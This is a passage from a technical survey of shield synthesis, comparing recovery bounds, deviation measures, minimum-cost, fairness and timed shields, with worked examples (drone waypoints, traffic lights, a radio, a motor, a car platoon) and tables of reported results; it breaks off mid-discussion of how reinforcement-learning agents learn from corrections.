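Humphrey and colleagues built shields for the 15-waypoint map, a smaller map with its first eight waypoints, and a 31-waypoint map that roughly doubles the original. For each shield, they report l, the fewest steps in which it can recover with the design's help. Rule 5a applies to the first sensor.

| Waypoints | Rules | States of the specification | l | Synthesis time in seconds |
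|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1, 4, 5a | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 5a | 100 | 6 | 307 |
| 15 | 1, 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 6 | 122 |
| 31 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Across the experiments, l ranges from 3 to 7 and the synthesis time from 0.52 to 690 seconds. The published run needs only rules 1 and 3, so the 19-state shield is enough to produce it. The paper gives no result for all six rules together. Deadlines enlarge the specification and slow synthesis, because the automaton must count the remaining steps at every waypoint. Adding the ten-step deadline of rule 6 to rule 1 increases the specification from 16 states to 115, and the synthesis time from 12 seconds to 690.

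The values of l are probably the highest level in the game, which is the longest catch-up from any position that the game includes. They cannot be the smallest k as the paper defines it, because that would always be 0. The highest level would also explain why l grows with the map, because after an error an uncooperative planner can move its assumed position far from the drone, and on a larger map the two then take longer to meet.

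For the three bus arbiter sets without a finite k, Könighofer and colleagues also report how many steps their admissible shields need to recover with the arbiter's help.

| Set | Steps with fail-safe mode | Steps without fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| G1+2+4+5 | 1 | 2 |
| G2+3+4 | 2 | 5 |
| G1+3+4+5 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers with the fail-safe mode are hard to interpret. In step 3 of the procedure, the shield also plans the design's outputs, including wrong ones. Since the fail-safe state counts as a success, the quickest way for the design to "help" can be to make a second error, after which the shield may never copy the design again. This might lower the recovery figures, although the sets with a finite k show a similar gap between the versions with and without the mode, and the design's help plays no part in those sets. Without the mode, a second error does not end the recovery phase, so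 the figures for that version describe cooperation in the ordinary sense.

### Designs that are neither hostile nor helpful

Humphrey and colleagues justify admissible shields by assuming that the operator and the planner do not work against the shield. They argue that the drone will therefore probably catch up when the operator or planner sends it back to an earlier waypoint or lets it wait, but they do not measure how often this happens. A planner that receives no information about the correction does not act to help the shield either, and only follows its orders.

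On the ring of four waypoints, the shield can recover even if the planner chooses commands without regard to the deviation. Suppose the planner chooses each of its three possible commands with equal probability. Two of them end the deviation, so the shield recovers with probability 2/3 in every step and needs 1.5 steps on average. The chance that it is still deviating after five steps is about 0.4 percent.

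When the planner follows a routine, the shield can have more trouble getting the drone back to where the planner assumes it is. In the next example, the operator has ordered a patrol around the ring. At the start, the planner assumes the drone is at loc12, but it is at loc15, as after step 3 of the published run. Only rule 1 applies.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner on patrol | loc13 | loc14 | loc15 | loc12 |
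| Shield that follows behind | loc12 | loc13 | loc14 | loc15 |
| Shield that goes to meet the planner | loc14 | loc14 | loc15 | loc12 |

The first shield stays one waypoint behind the planner forever. The second makes the same first move as the shield in the published run and copies the planner from step 2 on. Both first moves are admissible. After either move, a helpful planner could end the deviation in the next step, and for each move there is a planner that helps only the shield that made it. So neither strategy dominates the other, and an admissible shield may use the first one, which never stops deviating when the planner flies an ordinary patrol.

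One alternative is to model the design as random and maximize the probability of recovery. Faella considered this and gave examples of how it can fail. In the game with s₀, s₁ and s₂, every strategy wins with probability 0 against a random opponent, so maximizing that probability gives no reason to prefer trying over giving up. In another game, two strategies both win with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only one of them also wins against a hostile one. On the other hand, a third game has several admissible strategies, and only one of them achieves the best probability of winning against a random opponent, which is one half.

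For some applications, Faella suggested a strategy that forces a win where it can and maximizes the probability of winning elsewhere. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) reached a similar view in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. They name "Never Give Up!" as one of four goals for synthesized systems, and consider random models unsatisfactory as the only method but valuable where the system cannot force a win. For a shield, this would mean keeping every guaranteed recovery and choosing the remaining corrections by their expected cost. On the ring, a shield using a model in which the planner is likely to continue its patrol would choose loc14 in the first step.

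### Showing the operator only safe waypoints

Könighofer and colleagues used the same map again in 2017, but without an admissible shield. They dropped the planner from the scenario and let the operator choose each waypoint directly. Their shield acts before the choice. In every step it gives the operator a list of waypoints, which for state q and input x is the set

{a : δ(q, (x, a)) ∈ W},

where a is a waypoint, δ is the transition function of the specification and W its winning region. The operator may pick anything on the list. The paper calls this a *preemptive shield*, and it is an early form of the pre-shield described in the first section.

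The shield reads the waypoint the operator picks and updates its state. Nothing overrides that choice afterwards, so the operator's idea of the drone's position should match its real position. In the published run, loc12 would have been missing from the list in step 3, so the operator would have had to choose another waypoint and would have known where the drone was going. Because there are no deviations to recover from, it no longer matters whether the design cooperates.

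The shield also explains its restrictions, because an operator who sees only a list may not understand why a waypoint is missing. For each unsafe waypoint, the method computes an *unsafe core*, a smallest set of rules that is enough to make the choice unsafe. It can also leave out input signals that play no role. If the danger lies further ahead, the method computes a *counterstrategy*, a plan for the future inputs that leads to a violation whatever the operator does. Such a plan can branch in many ways, so the tool looks for a single sequence of inputs with the same effect. This sequence does not always exist, and finding it can take a long time, so the tool uses a heuristic.

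The paper's shield is built into AMASE, a flight simulator for drones. In the example, the drone is at loc11 and has spent two steps in the restricted zone. Rule 1 leaves loc3, loc10, loc11 and loc12 as options. Rule 3 removes the last two because they lie inside the zone, and the interface displays the reasons. The paper reports this demonstration and the synthesis times, but no trial measuring whether operators made fewer mistakes or understood the explanations.

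These shields are also much faster to build, taking 1.6 seconds for rules 1 and 6, compared with 690 seconds for the admissible shield. The 2017 synthesis ran on a faster computer, but it also included building shields for every subset of the rules, which the explanations require. Most of the speedup probably comes from the simpler construction, which needs only the winning region of the safety game, with no violation monitor that tracks sets of states and no Büchi game to solve.

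However, the preemptive shield covers fewer kinds of error. It prevents an operator from choosing an unsafe waypoint, but it cannot correct a command that translation software or the radio link corrupts afterward. Humphrey and colleagues included both kinds of corruption in their list of faults. A shield against them has to act after the operator's choice and replace the corrupted command. Unless it reports the change, the operator will again be wrong about where the drone is.

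## Measuring deviation: rival shields on the same specifications

At the crossing, shield B stops deviating sooner than shield A, so B is better by the measure k. Counting changed output bits instead can reverse that order. The crossing's output has two bits, one per road, with 1 for green. When the controller sends gg, shield B replaces it with rr, which changes both bits, while shield A keeps one road green and changes only one bit.

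Comparing the shields over long runs requires a complete rule for shield A. Suppose A corrects gg by keeping green on the road that already has it, or by giving green to the second road if both were red. If the controller's output would move green directly from one road to the other, A sends rr. Suppose the controller picks one of its four outputs at each step, at random and with equal probability. Shield B is then in RR after 60 percent of the steps. One of the four outputs is illegal in RR and two are illegal in each of the other states, so B deviates in 0.6 · 1/4 + 0.4 · 1/2 = 35 percent of all steps. The same calculation for A gives 40 percent.

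| Measure | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest k | 2 | 1 |
| Share of steps with a deviation | 40% | 35% |
| Changed bits per step, on average | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A random controller makes far more errors than a real one, but shield A's advantage in the last row does not depend on the error rate. After an isolated gg, shield B always changes two bits, while shield A changes one, and a second only if the controller next gives green to the other road.

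### Hard limits and soft preferences

An engineer choosing between such shields has to state which measure matters. In *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, Pandya and Wakankar make that choice part of the specification. They specify shields as formulas in Quantified Discrete Duration Calculus, a logic that can measure the length of a stretch of a run and count how often something happens in it. Their tool DCSynth builds the shield from the formulas. The shields are meant for a "system with sporadic errors", a controller whose output is high-quality but occasionally violates a critical requirement.

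Each formula is either a *hard requirement*, which must hold in every step of every run, or a *soft requirement*, which should hold as often as possible. The tool removes all outputs that could lead to violating a hard requirement and uses the soft requirements to choose among the rest. Safety is always a hard requirement. Limits on deviation can be hard too, while staying close to the design's output is a soft requirement.

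*DCSYNTH* describes the two older types of shield in terms that translate directly into hard requirements. Let errⱼ mean that the design violates the specification in step j, and let devⱼ mean that the shield deviates in step j.

| Shield | Hard limit on deviation | In symbols, for every step j |
|---|---|---|
| k-stabilizing | no more than k deviations in a row, if the design makes no new error in the k steps after the first | (¬errⱼ₊₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬errⱼ₊ₖ) → ¬(devⱼ ∧ … ∧ devⱼ₊ₖ) |
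| Burst-error | no deviation while the design meets the specification | ¬errⱼ → ¬devⱼ |

Taken alone, the first formula is weaker than the guarantee of the 2015 shield. It forbids only long runs of consecutive deviations, so with k = 2 a machine could deviate twice, copy the design once, and repeat this forever, even when the design is faultless. A soft requirement to match the design discourages such behavior. *DCSYNTH* stresses this role of soft requirements in its own "conservative" version of the burst-error shield, where they lead the shield to match the design as often as possible.

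Another advantage of a soft limit is that it cannot make synthesis fail. The two-choice specification has no k-stabilizing shield for any k, but it has a safe shield that deviates as little as possible. *DCSYNTH* accordingly claims to find a shield for every realizable specification. It also reports that in most cases its shields were smaller and faster to build than those of 2015 and 2016.

Pandya and Wakankar add their own type, the e,d-shield, which has two parameters. They build all three types with the same tool, so differences between the shields don't come from different solvers. They compare the shields by expected deviation, which is an average over possible inputs, and by the longest possible run of consecutive deviations.

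Their soft requirement is to keep the Hamming distance small, which is the measure in the last row of the table above. Shield A does better on this measure at the crossing. Choosing rr instead of a single green adds one bit to the distance immediately. With the random controller, starting from a single green instead of rr adds at most a quarter of a bit to the expected total of later changes, so the tool would not choose rr however far ahead it planned. If the engineer adds k = 1 as a hard requirement, however, only shield B remains, so the soft requirement no longer affects the choice.

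### Fewer deviations or shorter runs

The number of deviations and the length of the longest run can also rank shields differently. Suppose a radio can be off, transmit at low power or transmit at high power. It may use high power only after calibrating, which requires it to be off for two consecutive steps, and it stays calibrated from then on. A buggy controller alternates between low and high power without ever calibrating the radio.

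| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Deviations | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | low | high | low | high | low | high | low | high | | |
| First shield | low | off | low | off | low | off | low | off | 4 | 1 |
| Second shield | low | off | off | high | low | high | low | high | 2 | 2 |

Both shields correct the first error by switching the radio off. In step 3 the controller sends a legal output. The first shield copies it and loses the progress towards calibration, so it has to intervene again in step 4 and every second step after that. The second shield deviates once more, which completes the calibration, and never has to deviate again.

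The first shield's longest run of consecutive deviations is shorter, but the second shield deviates fewer times in total, and this gap grows in any longer execution with the same bug. Yet the first shield is 1-stabilizing and the second needs k = 2, so a search that starts at k = 1, like that of Bloem and colleagues, would never return the second. The burst-error formula also excludes the second shield, because that shield deviates from a legal output in step 3.

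With a soft requirement, DCSynth can find the second shield if it plans far enough ahead. It minimizes the expected deviation over a *horizon* of H steps. Suppose the controller picks each of its three outputs with equal probability, the radio has just been off for one step, and the controller now sends low. Overriding this output adds one deviation and prevents all later ones. Copying it adds none now but returns the radio to the start, where the expected number of future deviations depends on how many further steps DCSynth considers.

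| Further steps considered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deviations after copying low | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Cheaper choice | copy | copy | copy | copy | override | override |

The calculation does not depend on whether an error has occurred. If a controller correctly sends off and then low, a shield with a long horizon would still override the second output to prepare for errors that might never occur. That breaks the ban on unnecessary deviation, so an engineer who wants to keep the ban has to write it as a hard requirement. The expected values also depend on the probabilities. If high power were rare, copying would have the better expected value even over a much longer horizon.

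### When outputs are numbers

For a speed or a steering angle, the natural measure of deviation is the absolute difference |v′ − v| between the shield's value v′ and the design's value v. Counting changed steps treats a change in speed from 52 to 53 the same as a change from 52 to 102, and counting changed bits (the Hamming distance) gives a result that depends on how the numbers are encoded in binary.

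The methods in the earlier sections work with signals that are true or false. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends shields to the real-valued signals found throughout physical control systems. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses a more expressive specification language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how true-or-false signals may change over time, and "modulo theories" means that the formulas may also contain statements about richer data, such as comparisons between numbers.

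A standard way to handle these comparisons is to replace each one with a Boolean variable. One variable might stand for "v is at most 40" and another for "v is at least 60". An additional formula rules out impossible combinations, such as both of these being true. The synthesis algorithm then solves an ordinary game over the Boolean variables. At runtime the shield must turn its chosen combination back into a number, and it can pick the matching number closest to the design's value.

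The closest legal number is not always a good correction. Suppose a motor may run at speeds from 1 to 40 or from 60 to 100, because it vibrates dangerously in between. It must stop for at least one step to change from one range to the other. While the motor is stopped, a fault makes the controller send 52, and the controller then holds either 38 or 65. The table assumes that the shield always sends the closest legal speed after its first correction.

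| Correction of 52 | Change in that step | Later change, controller at 38 | Later change, controller at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 22 in every step | none |
| 40 | 12 | none | 25 in every step |
| 0 | 52 | none | none |

The closest speed to 52 is 60. If the controller then holds 38, the shield can legally send 0 or anything from 60 to 100. The closest is again 60, so the shield never stops the motor or returns to the lower range. A single error leads to an endless deviation, although a 1-stabilizing shield exists for this specification. That shield corrects every error to 0, which has the same role as rr at the crossing.

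Minimizing the total change over the recovery leads to a third choice. The shield could send 60 first and stop the motor in the next step if the controller then requests the lower range. The total change is then at most 8 + 40 = 48, less than the 52 of stopping at once, but the recovery takes up to two steps.

A recovery bound can still hold after the step from Boolean variables to numbers if the game over the Boolean variables first determines which range the shield must use, and the shield then picks the closest number within that range. In the example, the game for k = 1 gives "v = 0", which leaves only one number. The bound is lost if the shield picks the closest number first and accepts whatever range it lies in. Rules that compare a speed with the previous speed are harder to handle, because the exact number affects what is legal next, even within the same range.

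### Putting a price on interference

An engineer can also assign a cost to each correction. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) does this for groups of drones and other agents that share a shield. Each agent has its own goals, but their joint behavior must obey common safety rules. If two drones are about to collide, the shield can stop either one, and the operator may strongly prefer that it stop one rather than the other.

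The cost function c assigns each pair of agent and shield outputs a cost of 0 if they are equal and a positive cost otherwise. The *boolean* cost is 1 for any difference. The *counting* cost is the number of agents whose output the shield changes. Designers can give some agents higher costs than others. The cost of a *deviation period*, an unbroken run of deviations, is the sum of the costs within it. A shield is *locally optimal* if, after every possible trace, no other shield has a lower worst-case cost for the next deviation period. The paper notes that local optimality is useful mainly when errors are rare, because the shield does not account for costs after the current period.

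Bharadwaj and colleagues also model errors differently, assuming a real bug in how the agents interact rather than a fault that corrupted a correct output. They therefore judge each output by the state that the shield's own outputs have led to, without using the violation monitor's sets of states. The shield may deviate only if the agents' output would be wrong in that state.

This makes the game much smaller. It tracks only the state of the specification, two flags that mark a wrong output and a deviation, and a counter of consecutive wrong outputs. The counter stops at a limit b, which the designers assume the agents will not exceed. For a specification with N states, the game has at most 4 · N · (b + 2) positions. The crossing has four states, so with b = 2 the game has at most 64 positions, compared with at most 256 for the Büchi game in the two-choice section.

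If the shield may deviate only at wrong outputs, the assumption that no more than b of them come in a row guarantees that every deviation period ends within b steps, whatever corrections the shield picks. But whether an output is wrong depends on those corrections. In the two-choice example, suppose the design's first output is 11 and it sends 00 from then on. The design makes only one error if the shield corrects 11 to 00, but if the shield corrects it to 10, every later output counts as wrong and the design violates the assumption for every b. In the game, that violation counts as a success for the shield. Whether the bound b holds therefore depends on both the design and the shield, and designers cannot check it by examining the agents alone.

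At the crossing, shield A again does better under the counting cost, which treats each road's light as an agent. With up to b errors in a row, leaving one road green each time gives a total cost of at most b. If a shield starts with rr, the first correction adds 2 and each of the others may add 1, for a total of b + 1. The boolean cost is the same for both choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested locally optimal shields in two settings. In the first, two agents move on a grid with one charging station. They may not collide, and neither may enter the station in the step after the other leaves it. In the second, three simulated drones move packages in a warehouse with two rows of shelves. Synthesis first computes a permissive strategy that contains all safe shields, then selects the strategy within it that has the lowest penalty for interference.

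| Setting | b | Game states | Permissive strategy, seconds | Cheapest strategy, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 | 67 |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 | 830 |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 | 3,019 |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 | 9,822 |

With b = 5, synthesis for three drones takes about 3.7 hours in total on a laptop. The number of states also grows faster than the construction implies. The counter has seven values for b = 5, so it can multiply the number of states by at most seven, but the warehouse game grows about eighteenfold between b = 2 and b = 5.

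The results cover only synthesis. The warehouse shield has a higher penalty for interfering with an orange drone than with the other two, and a simulation demonstrates the shield. The paper does not report how much the penalties reduced interference compared with an ordinary shield.

### Interference without an error

The shields of Bharadwaj and colleagues may act only when an output is wrong. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) drop that condition in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, because a controller trained by machine learning can perform poorly in some situations without breaking any rule. For example, a traffic controller trained on evenly spread congestion may do badly at rush hour. A city may also want to prioritize buses or react to a road closure without retraining the controller.

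Their shield must guarantee a given level of performance with as little interference as possible. It plays a quantitative game, in which the players compete over a number instead of over winning or losing, and a probabilistic model represents the system under control. The game penalizes deviation instead of banning it when unnecessary, so a deviation is worthwhile if the gain in performance exceeds the penalty. If rush hour lasts for two hours, the shield may have good reason to keep overriding the controller for two hours, and a k-step limit on recovery would defeat the shield's purpose.

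*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to decisions about people. In its example, a company fills a team one place at a time with the help of an automated screening system, and the final team must be balanced between two language groups. The shield receives each decision as it is made and may change it. It minimizes the cost of its changes, with balance at the end as a hard constraint. It is given the number of decisions left and a probability distribution over future decisions and the cost of changing them.

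This can give an early intervention a lower expected cost than a late one. Suppose two places are left, at least one must go to a French speaker, and the system has just picked a German speaker for the first. Changing that decision has a cost of 1 because the best French-speaking candidate is almost as good. The system will pick another German speaker for the last place with a probability of 80 percent, and changing that decision would have a cost of 3. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.8 · 3 = 2.4, so the shield should act now. If the last change also had a cost of 1, waiting would have an expected cost of only 0.8 and would be better. A safety shield as defined in 2017 must copy the first decision, because the requirement can still be met afterward, so it cannot intervene early.

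*Fairness Shields* presents four algorithms. One guarantees fairness at the end of a fixed number of decisions. The other three guarantee it periodically, after every interval of a given length, and differ in how much computation they need and how close they come to the lowest cost. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the expected cost computed as the lowest may not be the lowest in practice, but the hard constraint does not rely on the distribution's probabilities.

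### A resource that is never granted

Every measure so far compares two outputs, but none captures how the difference affects the people or components that depend on the output. Könighofer and colleagues discuss, for example, an arbiter for two resources in which shielding stops one resource from ever being granted.

Suppose, for example, that the arbiter must not grant both resources in the same step, but a bug makes it grant both in every second step.

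| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter grants | both (wrong) | first | both (wrong) | first | both (wrong) | first |
| Shield that favors the first resource | first | first | first | first | first | first |
| Shield that favors the second resource | second | first | second | first | second | first |

Without a shield, the arbiter grants the second resource in every other step, but with the first shield nobody ever gets it. Yet both shields deviate in the same steps, change one bit each time and recover at once. They have the same k, number of deviations, longest run and Hamming distance, so none of these measures distinguishes the harmless shield from the harmful one.

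Costs can make this worse. If interfering with the first resource costs more than interfering with the second, the minimum-cost shield never grants the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also define *fair* shields. If an error can be corrected by changing either of two agents' outputs, and this happens infinitely often, a fair shield may not change the same agent's output every time. They build fair shields with a separate algorithm, but their experiments test only minimum-cost shields.

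A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every resource being granted again and again. A shield cannot enforce liveness the way it enforces safety. At any moment the grant may still come later, so a shield that deviates only when it must would wait forever. Könighofer and colleagues instead require the shield to preserve liveness, which means that if the design's own outputs have the property, the corrected outputs must have it too.

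Their repair is a game with two *Streett pairs*. A Streett pair consists of two sets of positions, E and F, and requires that any play that visits E infinitely often also visits F infinitely often. In the simple arbiter, one pair can express recovery if E contains every position and F contains the positions outside a recovery phase. The other can express liveness if E contains the positions in which the arbiter has just completed a round of granting each resource at least once, and F contains those in which the shield has done so. The first shield in the table loses this game because the arbiter keeps completing rounds while the shield never completes one. The second shield wins with this arbiter, but it would lose with one that alternates between "both" and "second", because the shield would never grant the first resource. A shield can work with either arbiter by alternating between the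 two corrections, which requires one bit of memory to record which resource it favored last.

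## A platoon of cars: recovery when the controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an *agent*, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward after each action. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every state it observes, and it adjusts this rule to collect more reward.

Unlike the bus arbiter and the drone planner, an agent usually observes its environment before each action, so it can detect the effects of a correction. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) put shields around a learned controller for a platoon of cars and restate the recovery guarantee in units of time instead of steps.

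### Rules with clocks

A *timed automaton* measures time with real-valued clocks instead of counting steps. The clocks all run at the same speed, and transitions can test a clock or reset it to zero. A state consists of one of finitely many locations and the value of every clock. There are infinitely many states, but the algorithms handle them in groups called zones, each described by a few inequalities.

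Suppose a controller must send each pulse within 5 seconds of the previous one. The automaton needs one location and one clock x, which every pulse resets. The controller can break this rule by doing nothing, so a shield that waited for a wrong output would act too late.

The timed game has three components. One monitor checks the design's outputs against the specification, and another checks the shield's outputs. A control automaton determines what the shield may do:

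- Before any error, it may only copy the design.
- After an error, it may send any output at any time.
- If any further delay would leave the winning region, it may act even though no error has occurred.

The shield wins if its own outputs never violate the specification, and UPPAAL TIGA, a tool for timed games, computes the winning strategy. In the example, the last rule applies at x = 5, when the shield has to send a pulse itself. The design might have been about to send one at that moment, so the ban on unnecessary deviation covers only traces that never reach such a limit.

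This game does not require the shield to resume copying the design after an error, so the basic timed shield has the same gap as the 2017 definition of a shield.

The paper also describes timed pre-shields, whose list of safe actions changes as the clocks run and includes waiting only when it is safe. In the example, the list contains "pulse" and "wait" until x reaches 5, and then only "pulse".

### Recovery within T time units

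To hand back control, the shield has to determine the design's state, which now includes clock values. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues use *fault models* for this. Each contains two copies of the specification, one for behavior before the fault and one for behavior after it, with a single faulty transition between them.

| Fault | What happens in the design |
|---|---|
| Go to next location | It sends a wrong output but continues in a location that a correct output could have reached |
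| Go to any location | It continues in an arbitrary location |
| Wrong reset | It sets a clock to zero at the wrong time |
| Missing reset | It fails to set a clock to zero |
| Swapped clocks | It exchanges the values of two or more clocks |

The first row matches the assumption behind the 2015 violation monitor, and the second matches the variant that tracks every state after an error. The clock faults have no counterpart in the earlier constructions.

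All fault models run in parallel. When the design does something that a model does not allow, such as staying silent for too long, the shield discards that model. Recovery ends when all remaining models match the actual state in location and in every clock value. A shield with *guaranteed recovery* always reaches this point eventually. A shield with *guaranteed time-bounded recovery* reaches it within T time units after the monitor detects the error.

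In the next run of the pulse example, a fault resets the controller's clock 2 seconds after a pulse.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | pulse | fault resets its clock | silent | pulse |
| Shield's output | pulse | none | pulse | pulse |
| Actual time since the last pulse | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller's clock | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At second 5 the shield sends the missing pulse. The controller sends its own at second 7, the shield copies it, and both clocks are at zero again. For this kind of fault, T = 5 is always enough, because the controller never waits more than 5 seconds by its own clock. T is measured from second 5, when the error becomes visible, although the fault occurred at second 2.

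Adding one more rule can break the guarantee. Suppose pulses must also be at least 1 second apart, and the fault resets the controller's clock after half a second.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | pulse | fault resets its clock | silent | pulse | silent | pulse |
| Shield's output | pulse | none | pulse | none | pulse | none |

The shield has to block the controller's pulse at second 5.5 because it comes too soon after the shield's own pulse, and the same thing happens at 10.5 and every 5 seconds after that. An extra pulse at second 7 would let the shield copy the controller's pulse at 10.5, but a different controller could correctly send its next pulse at 7.5. Whatever times the shield picks, a controller that sends each pulse half a second after the shield's still follows both rules when timed from its own pulses. So no shield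 can guarantee recovery for this specification.

Bloem, Jensen and colleagues describe a simpler case where recovery is impossible. If a design never resets one of its clocks and a fault changes that clock's value, the two values can never match again. Covering every possible fault of a given type can also require exponentially many fault models, which may make synthesis infeasible for large specifications.

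The guarantee assumes a single *transient* error, with correct behavior before and after it. In this respect it is narrower than the guarantee of a k-stabilizing shield without the fail-safe mode, which covers any number of errors. This assumption also fits learned controllers poorly, because a policy that drives too close to the car ahead will probably do so whenever the same situation arises.

### The platoon experiment

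Bloem, Jensen and colleagues built basic timed shields for this experiment, rather than the ones with recovery guarantees. In the platoon, an agent controls the cars that follow a leader. Cars can drive at up to 20 m/s and can choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² in every time unit. During training, the leader picks each acceleration with equal probability. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, which is higher for a shorter platoon, and loses 1 if any two neighboring cars are at most 5 m or at least 200 m apart.

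A safety shield and a reward can favor different behavior. This example assumes that a time unit is one second and that no car reverses. Two cars drive at 20 m/s, 24 m apart, and the follower keeps its speed for one more second. If the leader brakes fully from now on, it stops after 100 m. The follower needs 120 m if it brakes fully after that second, so the gap shrinks to 4 m. A shield therefore has to make the follower brake at once. But the probability that a random leader brakes ten times in a row is only (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, and if it brakes one time fewer, the gap stays above 5 m, so an agent that learns from rewards has little reason to keep a longer distance.

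The training results fit this. Over 20 training phases, agents without a shield collected considerably more reward than agents with one, which the paper attributes to the low risk of a crash with a random leader. The execution phase tested three arrangements in runs that lasted 2,000 time units or until a crash.

| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 runs, no shield | Reward per run, no shield | Reward, shield in execution only | Reward, shield in training and execution |
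|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

(The paper gives the number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. Only 1,000 is consistent with the results, because the ten-car runs lasted 544 time units on average, which is impossible if fewer than a tenth of them ended early.)

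With a shield there were no crashes. When the shield was added after training, the reward per run also rose for two, eight and ten cars, but mostly because the runs lasted longer. Dividing the reward by the average length of a run removes this effect.

| Cars | Reward per time unit, no shield | Reward per time unit, shield in execution only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
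| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

By this measure the shield reduced the reward by about a third for two and four cars and by very little for larger platoons. The number of cars may not be the reason, because the experiment used one trained controller for each platoon size, and the authors note that these controllers had settled in different local optima. The ten-car controller may have been hard to train, since its network has one output for every combination of accelerations, or 59,049 outputs for ten followers.

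The paper does not report how often the shields intervened or how long their deviations lasted. Lost reward is a poor substitute for these measurements, because one long intervention and many short ones can reduce reward by the same amount. The platoon results are evidence that the shields prevented crashes, but not that they returned control quickly.

### Replacing unsafe actions

The usual way of shielding an agent comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. The construction needs the safety rules and an *abstraction* of the environment, a coarse finite model that must allow everything the real environment can do.

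One example is a 100-liter hot water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, since 6 more liters could flow in before the valve may close again. The agent can optimize for saving energy without being given any of this information. The game for this shield has 602 states.

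The shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one fixed for that situation during the shield's construction. It then updates its state with the executed action, not the one the agent chose. Like the minimum-cost shields of the previous section, it therefore checks every action against the actual state and needs no violation monitor.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and never deviates unnecessarily, but they state no bound on recovery. An agent can choose unsafe actions for any number of steps in a row, and the shield will replace all of them.

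### What the agent can see

What the agent observes partly determines how likely such runs of corrections are. For example, a robot has to drive east from column 0 to column 3 of a warehouse and then turn north. Shelves block the way north from the other columns. A forklift crosses column 3 in step 3, so the shield makes the robot wait. The shield also replaces every later unsafe move with waiting.

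| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sees its position | east | east | east (blocked) | east | north | north | 1 |
| Robot that learns of corrections one step late | east | east | east (blocked) | north (blocked) | east | north | 2 |
| Robot that follows a stored route | east | east | east (blocked) | north (blocked) | north (blocked) | north (blocked) | 4, and no end |

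The robot that sees its position detects in step 4 that it is still in column 2 and drives on. The robot with late information first tries to turn in the wrong column and detects its mistake one step later. The robot with the stored route never detects the mistake. The drone planner deviated endlessly for the same reason.

A better correction for the last robot would be to replace "north" with "east" in step 4. This takes the robot to column 3, and the shield can then copy its commands from step 5 on. A k-stabilizing shield is built to find corrections like this. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues does not rank it above waiting, because both are equally safe.

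The example suggests that a long mismatch arises mainly when a controller keeps hidden state, follows a stored plan or receives old observations. This is an inference from how the shields work, and no experiment described in this section compares recovery times with and without state feedback. The conditions that Alshiekh and colleagues set for learning give it some indirect support. One of their grid-world rules forbids a robot to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position does not show how long it has been there, so they let the agent observe the shield's state as well. They drop this requirement only if the environment's current state contains everything the shield needs.

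However, state feedback does not prevent repeated errors. Suppose the forklift parks in column 3 and the robot's policy depends only on the robot's own position. In column 2, the robot chooses "east" and has to wait. In the next step it correctly observes that it is still in column 2 and makes the same choice, so the shield has to deviate in every step until the forklift leaves. Even with perfect observation, the length of a deviation therefore depends on how the agent acts in a state where the shield has just overruled it.

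### Learning from a correction

Training can change that response. After the shield replaces an action, the agent uses the reward it receives to update its estimate of the executed action. For the replaced action, Alshiekh and colleagues describe either penalizing it or giving it the same reward as the executed action.

The choice can determine whether the agent learns to avoid corrections or to rely on them. Suppose a car reaches a crossing and cannot detect whether it is clear, but the shield can. In four cases out of five, driving on is safe and earns 1. In the fifth, the shield makes the car stop, which earns 0. The agent learns the average value of each action.

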